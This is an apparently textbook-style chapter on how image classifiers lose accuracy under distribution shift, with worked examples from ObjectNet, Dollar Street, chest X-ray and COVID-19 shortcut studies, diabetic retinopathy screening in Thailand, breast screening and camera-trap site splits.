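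They tested 100 networks, and every one scored lower than on ImageNet, by 15.7 to 42.3 points. The most accurate, VOLO, fell from 87.0% to 57.2%. Its accuracy varied with the flaws that workers had noted in the pictures:

| Photographs | Number | VOLO's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3,949 | 59.7% |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 56.9% |
| Too dark | 287 | 55.4% |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 54.7% |
| Too bright | 320 | 53.1% |
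| Rotated | 1,112 | 49.6% |
| Object obscured | 169 | 40.8% |

Blur and bad framing explain little of the gap, even though the photographers could not see the screen. On the photographs without flaws, VOLO still scored 27.3 points below its ImageNet accuracy. Its accuracy on perfectly clean photographs may be somewhat higher, because the "no flaw" group includes some pictures on which workers disagreed. Workers judged only 7,147 photographs, but the groups with and without flaws add up to 9,142, so about 2,000 pictures are in both.

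Other features of the design may have widened the gap or narrowed it. The ImageNet scores appear to cover all 1,000 classes, while the new set has only 200, mostly everyday things. If everyday things are harder to classify than the animals that make up much of ImageNet, part of the gap comes from the choice of classes rather than from who took the pictures. But two people had to recognise an object before its picture could enter the set, which removed the worst photographs, and a blind person using the same classifier would send it those too.

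### Homes with different incomes

A classifier may also do better in some homes than in others. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* using Dollar Street, a photo collection. Its photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. DeVries and colleagues removed abstract classes such as "most loved item", which left 20,455 photographs in 117 classes.

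Researchers tested the image recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, along with a network trained on a public dataset from Tencent. Each system gave five answers per photograph. The services use different vocabularies, so people judged whether any of the five answers matched the photograph's label. Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. It was about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for photographs from the United States.

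Poor homes are concentrated in certain countries, so the income gap might be a gap between countries. When DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the 2,221 photographs from India, accuracy again rose with income, which suggests that both income and country matter.

The systems failed partly because the same kind of object looks different from place to place. Most of the services labeled soap from a home in Nepal as food, such as cheese or bread. The surroundings also differ. For example, a toothbrush may be in a home that has no bathroom. DeVries and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers collect training pictures. Few of the pictures in ImageNet and two other large datasets come from Africa, India, China or South-East Asia, and collectors usually search with English words. A Flickr search for the Hindi word for "wedding" returns pictures that look quite different from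 those for the English word.

Some of the measured gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street labels certain things by their use, so a photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show pots that a poor family uses to keep food cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) cites a straw mat labelled "bed". A system that answers "mat" is marked wrong even though it has recognised the object. The meaning of the labels therefore changes along with the pictures, which is a concept shift, and this affects poorer homes more. *Culture Affordance Atlas* gives each photograph both a description of the function ("object used for sleeping") and the usual name of the object shown. Scoring the systems on the object names would show how much of the income gap comes from labelling objects by their use.

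For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same class and noted differences in pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden. Researchers can use these notes to check which differences are most common among the errors in each income group.

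### ObjectNet scores in 2025 and 2026

The ObjectNet gap that Barbu and colleagues measured has largely disappeared for the best networks. These networks train on billions of web images and the text that accompanies them, learning to give each image and its text similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, the network picks the class name whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the network needs no labelled examples of the classes.

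Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, tested their own networks and two rival families on both the 113 shared classes and all 313. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ViE*, added a newer network that uses only part of itself for each image. These are the zero-shot scores:

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 classes | ObjectNet, 313 classes | Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
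| SigLIP 2, small | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| InternVL-C | 83.2% | 80.6% | 67.2% | 58.2% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 62.3% |
| MoE-ViE, largest | 85.1% | 87.0% | not reported | not reported |

The largest networks score higher on the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet than on ImageNet's full 1,000. Fewer classes are easier to tell apart, so the higher score doesn't mean ObjectNet's photographs are easier. A fair comparison would use ImageNet pictures of the same 113 classes, as Barbu and colleagues did.

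Bolya and colleagues included all 313 classes because the usual test, which is limited to classes shared with ImageNet, rewards networks for doing well on those classes in particular. Their largest network leads InternVL-C by 7.6 points on the shared classes and by 11.8 on the full set. Its own accuracy falls from 88.2% to 79.0%, partly because it has more labels to confuse. The shared classes supply 18,574 of the 50,000 photographs, and extra labels can only turn right answers into wrong ones. If the score counts every photograph equally, the network must therefore get at least 73.6% of the remaining photographs right to reach 79.0% overall. Its progress evidently extends well beyond ImageNet's classes.

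### Did web training close the gap?

More varied training images seem to help. In Bafghi and Gurari's test on photographs taken by blind people, ten networks with larger training sets scored 3.7 points higher on average than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Sixty networks built with special methods to handle distortions and other disturbances had almost no such advantage.

Web images alone are not enough, because accuracy also depends on the network and the training method. Zhang and colleagues trained two ordinary networks on the same web collection. The smaller one, which divides each picture into coarser pieces, scored 67.5% on ImageNet and 50.6% on ObjectNet. The larger, finer one scored 79.7% and 74.9%, gains of about 12 and 24 points. Bolya and colleagues gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet by cropping, flipping and recolouring training images more heavily, and about one point by adding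 22 million captioned videos.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, measured how much a network's output differs between two ImageNet pictures of the same class, relative to two pictures of different classes. Across 27 networks, those with more consistent outputs within a class also did better on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation stayed above 0.9 after they adjusted for ImageNet accuracy. This fits the view that success on ObjectNet depends on ignoring how a picture presents an object, though the correlation doesn't prove that it does.

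A less flattering explanation is that the training data now include the test conditions. Billions of web images probably include many phone photos of household objects on beds and floors, taken at odd angles. Whether a network learned to cope with unfamiliar angles or had seen them all before hardly matters to someone who wants an app that recognises a kettle, but it does matter for predicting how the network will perform in conditions the web does not cover. ObjectNet tested networks trained on ImageNet under new conditions, but those conditions may not be new to networks trained on the web.

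The test images may also have entered the training data, since ObjectNet has been online since 2019. The one-pixel red border can reveal copies, but only in the original files, because shrinking a picture can blur the border away. Outsiders cannot look for copies in MoE-ViE's training data, which includes 1.5 billion proprietary image-text pairs. Still, a few copies could not produce scores this high. If a network were 75% accurate on new photographs and always right on those it had already seen, it would need to have seen more than half of the test set to reach 88.2%.

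Adaptive overfitting may also have raised some scores. Bolya and colleagues tuned their training method while tracking its average score on six test sets, including ObjectNet, and they mention ObjectNet as a reason for the heavier cropping and recolouring. This tuning could explain only a few points, far less than the whole improvement.

Accuracy has improved much less on Dollar Street than on ObjectNet. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 14.4 points higher than the small one on ObjectNet's shared classes, but only 3.4 points higher on Dollar Street. For Perception Encoder, the gains were 16.3 and 10.2 points. One possible reason is that the web has many pictures of household objects in odd places but few from the poorest homes. Another is that labels such as "bed" for a straw mat limit how high a model can score. The published figures average over all incomes, so they do not show whether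 the gap between rich and poor homes has narrowed since 2019.

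## Medical images from other hospitals and clinics

Hospitals differ in their scanners, staff and how ill their patients are, all of which affect the images. Medical researchers call a test on new patients from the training hospital internal validation, and a test on patients from elsewhere external validation. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did both for chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their results show how a test set that pools patients from several hospitals can make a model look much better than it is at any one of them.

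### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The X-rays came from three American institutions:

| Source | X-rays | Share labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University's network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's rate is high partly because most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to move. The labels also mean slightly different things. The program that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

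Zech and colleagues trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai collections by patient and used the Indiana images only for testing. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

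| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The Mount Sinai model's AUC fell by 0.085 on NIH images, from 0.802 to 0.717. The model trained at NIH reached only 0.750 on those images, so 0.052 of the fall is due to images that are harder, or more noisily labelled, for both models. The other 0.033 is due to shift. The NIH model's AUC fell by only 0.055 on Mount Sinai's images, but it was 0.107 below the Mount Sinai model's AUC there. The 0.107 gap may overstate the effect of the shift, because the Mount Sinai model had about ten times as many examples of pneumonia to learn from.

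The single-hospital models did not do significantly worse on X-rays from Indiana than on X-rays from the hospitals where they were trained. This is only weak evidence that they transferred well, because the Indiana set had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the confidence intervals extend about 0.08 either way.

### How recognising the hospital raises the score

The model trained on both sources has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.805 and 0.733 on its two halves. Unlike an average, the pooled AUC can be higher than both because it also includes pairs of X-rays from different hospitals, which can be very easy to rank.

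Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. Let *a* be Mount Sinai's share of the X-rays with pneumonia and *b* its share of those without. If ties count as half, then:

AUC = (1 + *a* − *b*) / 2

In the full collections, Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia and 27,881 of the 138,648 without. This makes *a* 0.915, *b* 0.201 and the AUC 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on the held-out images and got an AUC of 0.861. A program that used the rule and could not detect pneumonia would therefore score higher than every single-hospital result in the table.

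In about 73% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUC, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH. To reach a pooled AUC of 0.931, the model must have ranked at least about 98% of those pairs correctly. Pairs from a single hospital are a better test of whether the model can detect pneumonia, and it did no better on those than before.

The effect is even larger when the model's scores are converted to yes-or-no answers. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the model detected 95% of the pneumonia cases. On the pooled set, it then correctly labeled 70.6% of the X-rays without pneumonia as negative. That figure was 45.1% on Mount Sinai's images alone and 23.4% on NIH's.

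A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Networks that identify which dataset a web photograph came from are far less accurate. One clue in the X-rays was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source. The network divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

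The same problem exists inside a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The team later looked through the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital had stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. A hospital that trains and tests a model only on its own patients could miss this shortcut.

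### Changing only the disease rates

The natural collections differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also built five artificial ones to isolate the effect of disease rates. Each had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The five differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The "hospital alone" column below shows the results of the formula above for the resulting pneumonia rates.

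| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Model's AUC, pooled test | Model's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The pooled score rises as the hospitals' pneumonia rates diverge, whichever hospital has the higher rate. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut, since a model that relied only on signs of disease should not have improved.

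It is less certain that the shortcut made the models worse elsewhere. All four unbalanced models scored lower in Indiana than the balanced one, as expected if they had relied less on the lungs. But with only 39 cases, the interval around each Indiana score extends about 0.09 either way, and the model trained on both full collections had the highest Indiana score, at 0.815. Its apparent loss from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore comes mostly from an inflated internal score. Pooling does not seem to have damaged the model, but a hospital in Indiana that relied on the 0.931 would still have overestimated how well it would perform there.

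### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the formula gives an AUC of 1. Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on such data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They also assembled a second dataset in which both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain. Even there, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, at a different time.

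Networks trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on held-out images from that dataset and much worse on images from the other. In the version of the study later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on the first dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the second. DeGrave and colleagues describe the first fall as a loss of half the network's performance, which is right if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing.

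A matched reference model does not help measure how hard the Spanish images are, because a network trained on them would also use that dataset's shortcuts to get a near-perfect score. The team instead tested other explanations one at a time. Simpler networks' scores fell as much. The labels also differed, since the Spanish ones came from laboratory tests and some infected patients may have had normal lungs. But the gap remained when the team counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

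To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps of the most influential pixels. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the image edges and arrows that authors had drawn on published figures. Because a few heat maps can support almost any explanation, as the crop-leaf studies showed, the team also edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold, from one in a million to roughly even. The odds for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280, though the network still classified it as positive. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more.

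There were other shortcuts besides the markers. When the team cropped the images to the central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the networks, the external scores did not improve. Patients' positions also differed between positive and negative images, and cropping does not remove that difference.

Some shortcuts may even have raised the external scores. In both datasets, COVID-19 was more common among men than women, and networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly. A network that used sex as a clue would gain accuracy on both test sets, so comparing the two scores could not reveal the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They based this judgement on several experiments, none of which measured the share directly.

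Better data helped more than a different network. Training on positive and negative images from the same Spanish collection raised the AUC on the first dataset from 0.70 to 0.80. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

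Scores can also fall within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. The first set dated from February 2020 to February 2021, and the second extended to January 2022. The AUC was 0.76 on held-out patients from the first set and 0.67 on the second.

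### How common is the loss?

For a long time, most researchers in medical imaging did not check whether their models worked on images from other hospitals and clinics. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of deep learning papers from 2015 to 2019, included 535 articles. Its findings on external validation come from 77 of them, about one in seven.

Where researchers did run external tests, the average drop in performance was often modest. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* pooled published results and found an AUC of 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones. Sensitivity (the medical term for recall) was 89% in internal tests and 83% in external ones. The internal figures come from 15 studies and the external ones from 8, so the difference may partly reflect different models and tasks.

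*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* avoids that problem by listing internal and external results for the same models, though it covers only six studies, from 2022 to 2025. Four of them give these results:

| Task | Measure | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or neither on chest CT | AUC | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 |
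| Bone metastases on CT | Accuracy | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions on MRI | AUC | 0.95 | 0.933 |

The multiple sclerosis model's training data included artificial images made by another network. Without those images, its external AUC was 0.836. The review needs some care, since its table describes a study of scans of the nasopharynx, behind the nose, as detecting prostate cancer. A handful of published successes can't show how often models fail, because developers whose model does badly at a second hospital have less reason to publish the result.

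Recent general-purpose networks have also transferred well in at least one large comparison. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* started from networks pretrained on ordinary images, including DINOv3, a successor to the DINOv2 network described earlier. It trained them on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on two others, including ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. Across five versions, the AUC fell by only 0.009 to 0.027. DINOv3 was probably not the reason for the small drop, because a network that started from ImageNet lost just as little on ChestX-ray14. Each test set came from a single collection, so the networks could not gain from the cross-hospital pairs that inflated the 0.931.

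*NeuroPlast* describes a classifier trained on close-up images of skin lesions from Vienna. On images from Barcelona, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it recognised fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. Overall accuracy understates the harm to patients with melanoma, who most need a correct diagnosis, because a model can keep much of its score by classifying common harmless moles correctly while missing about four in five melanomas.

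### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Usually, a nurse photographs the retina and sends the picture to a specialist, who may take ten weeks to reply. Google built a system that can grade the photograph within ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests.

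For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven Thai clinics. The developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality to avoid unreliable results. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

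Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected picture, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. The internet connection also caused delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning. Some nurses benefited, including one who had screened 1,000 patients alone and whom the researchers called "unstoppable" with the tool.

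None of these problems lowers accuracy as researchers usually measure it. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, 2018) had compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme. Such a test can measure how well an algorithm reads usable photographs, but a clinic also needs to know how many of its photographs will be usable.

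### Which patients belong in the denominator

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 780 with clear photographs and 220 with poor ones. The system gets 96% of the clear photographs right and would get 80% of the poor ones right.

| | Grades every photograph | Refuses the poor ones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 925 | 749 |
| Wrong results | 75 | 31 |
| No result | 0 | 220 |
| Accuracy on graded photographs | 92.5% | 96.0% |
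| Patients with a correct result | 92.5% | 74.9% |

Refusing the poor photographs raises the accuracy a paper would report by 3.5 points. Of the 220 patients refused, 176 would have received a correct result and 44 a wrong one. Refusal may well be the better policy, depending on what happens to these patients afterwards.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have sight-threatening disease, including 22 whose photographs the system refuses. If the system finds 91% of the cases among the photographs it grades, it finds 71 of the other 78. The published sensitivity would be 91% however many of the refused patients see a specialist, but the number of cases the clinic finds would vary. It would find 93 of the 100 if all the refused patients go and the specialist makes no mistakes, 82 if half go, and 71 if none go.

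The share of patients affected can also be larger than the share of photographs rejected. If a clinic takes one photograph of each eye and the system rejects 21% of photographs independently, about 38% of patients (1 − 0.79²) have at least one photograph rejected. But a patient's two eyes tend to have similar pupils and to be photographed under the same room lighting, so rejections would often occur together, and the true figure would lie between 21% and 38%.

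Patients with ungradable images are also not a random sample. Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, note that screening works well when drops have widened the pupils, but that community programmes often cannot use drops, and handheld cameras often fail without them. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 7.6% of the people screened had an ungradable image and no result from a follow-up examination with a microscope. They were older than the others, with an average age of 72. At their next screening, 10.0% had retinopathy, 61.6% had none and 28.4% were ungradable again. The share with retinopathy could be anywhere from 10% to 38%, depending on how many of those still ungradable had it, so leaving these people out could bias an estimate considerably.

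A larger trial in Thailand gave better results. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) used a system at nine primary care sites and analyzed results from 7,651 patients. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked each image as a safeguard. Its specificity, the share of patients without such disease whom it correctly cleared, was 95.4%, almost the same as the specialists'. A separate panel of specialists made the reference diagnoses.

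The accuracy of 94.7% has a confidence interval from 93.0% to 96.2%. That is about the width expected from 750 independent patients. An interval based on all 7,651 would be much narrower, so the panel probably graded only a sample. The trial also left out anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all. It referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, but this includes people with signs of disease, people with poor vision and people whose images the system could not grade. A clinic planning its specialist appointments would want a separate count for each group.

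This trial is good evidence that the system can read photographs from ordinary Thai clinics about as well as a specialist, but it does not show that fewer people will go blind. In a comment on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) note that the expected benefits, such as more patients keeping their specialist appointments, are still unproven. They add that a correct referral helps little where no specialist is available.

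### Breast screening with local thresholds

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a panel settles some of the cases. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a test of Google's system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months, so they could also count cancers that the original readers had missed. The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, without a loss of specificity. It also flagged 25% of the interval cancers, those that appeared between screenings after both readers had missed them.

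Xi and Golden work for Google. They compare the system with human readers rather than with its own earlier held-out score, so their results don't measure the size of any accuracy gap. The comparison does account for the difficulty of the images, since the readers and the system assessed the same women.

This study differed from the studies of COVID-19 detectors in three ways. Women with and without cancer came from the same services, so recognising a service would have helped the system much less. The researchers also checked whether the system had marked the right place in the breast, because a model relying on a scanner's traces would often mark the wrong one. Finally, they chose a separate threshold for each service. A model can rank patients well at a new hospital but still raise too many alarms because all its scores are somewhat higher there. The AUC does not reveal this problem, but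 a new threshold can correct it. Zech and colleagues had seen the problem in their own models, whose estimated probabilities of pneumonia were badly wrong at other hospitals.

Thresholds can also go out of date. The researchers ran the system on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites in London, without letting it affect care, and found that the new mammograms differed from the historical training data. They monitored how many women the system would have recalled for further tests and adjusted the thresholds during the study.

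In a separate experiment, 22 human readers settled disputed cases after seeing the system's opinion next to that of the first reader. The combination did about as well as two human readers, with an estimated 46% fewer readings. The reduction was less than half partly because about 8.7% of cases, such as those of women with breast implants, still needed two human readers. In 93 cases of cancer, the system correctly recommended a recall but the human readers overruled it.

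## Camera traps at new locations

A wildlife collection usually comes from dozens or hundreds of cameras, so researchers can test a model at new sites by keeping some of the cameras out of the training set. They don't need to take new photographs, whereas testing an X-ray model elsewhere requires images from a second hospital. Models that identify animals well in images from cameras used in training often do much worse on images from new ones.

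### Near-identical frames on both sides of a split

A camera trap is an unattended camera, usually strapped to a tree, that takes pictures when it senses heat or movement. According to Google Research's *Where wild things roam*, a trigger typically produces a burst of images over a few seconds. The images show the same animal against the same background, often in almost the same pose.

A random split assigns each of these frames to training or test separately. Suppose 80% of the images go into training and every burst has three frames. A test image then has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one other frame from its burst in the training set. With bursts of five, the chance is 99.8%. A program could therefore score very well by copying the label of the most similar training image, without learning what bobcats look like in general.

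Keeping each burst entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set removes these near-duplicates, but the background still repeats because the camera never moves. Suppose 70% of the animals at one camera are deer. A classifier that recognises the background can label every animal there "deer" and be right 70% of the time, even on days it wasn't trained on. This shortcut doesn't work at a new camera, where the background is unfamiliar.

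Many researchers still don't test for this. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 journal articles published since 2020 and found that 30% used only a random split. It also describes an insect detector whose mean average precision was 96.1% on its original test set and 25.8% on field images. The field images included no near-duplicates of training frames, but they also showed different insects and more overgrown vegetation, so it is unknown how much of the drop was due to duplicates.

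### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much accuracy drops at new camera locations. They randomly chose 20 locations in the American Southwest, close enough together to have much the same animals and plants. The 57,868 images show 15 kinds of animal, and some contain no animal.

The team took training images from ten locations, used nine others as new test locations and kept one for validation. At the ten training locations, they set aside the images from odd-numbered days for testing. This test on familiar cameras was stricter than a random split because its images came from different days than the training images. Alternating the days also meant that both sets covered the same seasons. When the team had used a single cut-off date instead, changes in vegetation and animals had made the test harder.

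These are the classifier's error rates on images that contain an animal. In the rows for bursts, the classifier's most confident answer on any frame counts as its answer for the whole burst.

| Input | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 |
| Whole image, by burst | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.83 |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 |
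| Cropped animal, by burst | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.71 |

Cropping the pictures to the animal halved the gap, which is consistent with the classifier having used the background. But the error rate on cropped animals still more than doubled at new cameras. As in PlantVillage, a picture with most of its background removed still carries traces of the lighting and the camera. People drew the crop boxes by hand, so the cropped results are somewhat optimistic about performance in practice.

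Beery and colleagues considered whether differences in species mix explained the gap. They probably explain little of it, because the overall mix was similar in both test sets. Some of the gap could come from images at the new locations being harder to classify, which the study couldn't check without a matched reference model trained at those locations. Random selection makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but still possible with only nine locations.

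More pictures from the same cameras would not have helped much. Accuracy at new locations on images cropped to the animal was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The team also estimated that a class needs 10,000 training images to have the same error rate at new locations as it has with 500 at familiar ones. This estimate is rough, because the fitted lines it is based on explain about a quarter of the variation between classes.

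Performance dropped much less at new cameras for finding animals than for identifying them. To find an animal, a network draws a box around it, and the box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Mean average precision fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to about 71% at new ones. When the team used the most confident box in each burst, the difference was less than one percentage point, because an animal hidden in one frame is often visible in the next.

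*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed using a general detector to find animals anywhere in the world and a classifier trained on a smaller set of local images to identify them. This design is now common, and 52 of the 201 studies in Alsini's review name one such detector, MegaDetector.

### How to split a collection by camera

A group split by camera needs no new pictures, only a record of which camera took each one. The iWildCam dataset in *WILDS*, with 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries, shows how it works:

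1. List the camera, burst and date of every image.
2. Shuffle the cameras, not the images, and assign each camera as a whole. *WILDS* assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing.
3. At the training cameras, set aside the images from some days as a familiar-camera test set, and keep every burst together.
4. Look for leftovers. If a training camera had so few days that it was missing from one of the parts, *WILDS* put all its images into training. It also removed test images of species that were absent from training.
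5. Choose the model's settings on the validation cameras, then score the finished model on both test sets.

The difference between the two scores estimates how much a model's score drops at a new camera. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of cameras as well as the number of images. The busiest iWildCam camera took 8,494 pictures, while the median camera took 194. If the busiest camera were in the test set, it would supply a fifth of the images.

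A group split cannot show the effect of anything all the cameras share. The iWildCam images come from one organisation, the Wildlife Conservation Society, and other collections often cover a single region or use one set of labelling rules. A park run by another organisation may differ in all these respects. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) therefore took its test images from another region, where some of the species were different.

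Even within one survey, testing on new cameras may not show the full loss in performance. *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (Norman, 2022) used images from tropical forest with varying levels of disturbance. The average F1 was 0.32 at new cameras in forest with a familiar level of disturbance and 0.27 in forest with a level absent from training, according to Alsini's review. Cropping helped much more here than in the American Southwest, raising F1 from 0.27 to 0.73, compared with 0.77 under familiar conditions.

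### Results from iWildCam and tissue slides

*WILDS* trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on the iWildCam training cameras and obtained these scores:

| Test images | Number | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cameras, other days | 8,154 | 47.0% | 75.7% |
| 32 new cameras (validation) | 14,961 | 37.4% | 62.7% |
| 48 new cameras (test) | 42,791 | 31.0% | 71.6% |

Between the first and last rows, macro-F1 falls by 16 points but accuracy falls by only 4. About a third of all iWildCam images are empty, and a few common species make up much of the rest, so a model can keep most of its accuracy while failing on rare animals. A program that labeled every image in the collection "empty" would have an accuracy of 34% but a macro-F1 of about 0.3%, because it would score zero on the other 181 labels. *WILDS* ranks models by macro-F1 because the rare species are often the ones ecologists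 most need to monitor.

Results also differ between the two groups of new cameras, with higher accuracy but lower macro-F1 on the test cameras than on the validation cameras. *WILDS* attributes this partly to the validation cameras having fewer empty images, and partly to rare species that appear in only one group. An evaluator who had only the 32 validation cameras would have reported an accuracy gap of 13 points instead of 4.

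*WILDS* applies the same idea to other kinds of group, such as hospitals, laboratory batches, product reviewers and software projects. In the tissue-slide task, the network was trained to recognise tumours on slides from three Dutch hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2% on other patches of slides from those hospitals, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth. The benchmark's builders chose the fifth hospital for testing because its slides looked the most different, so it is not typical.

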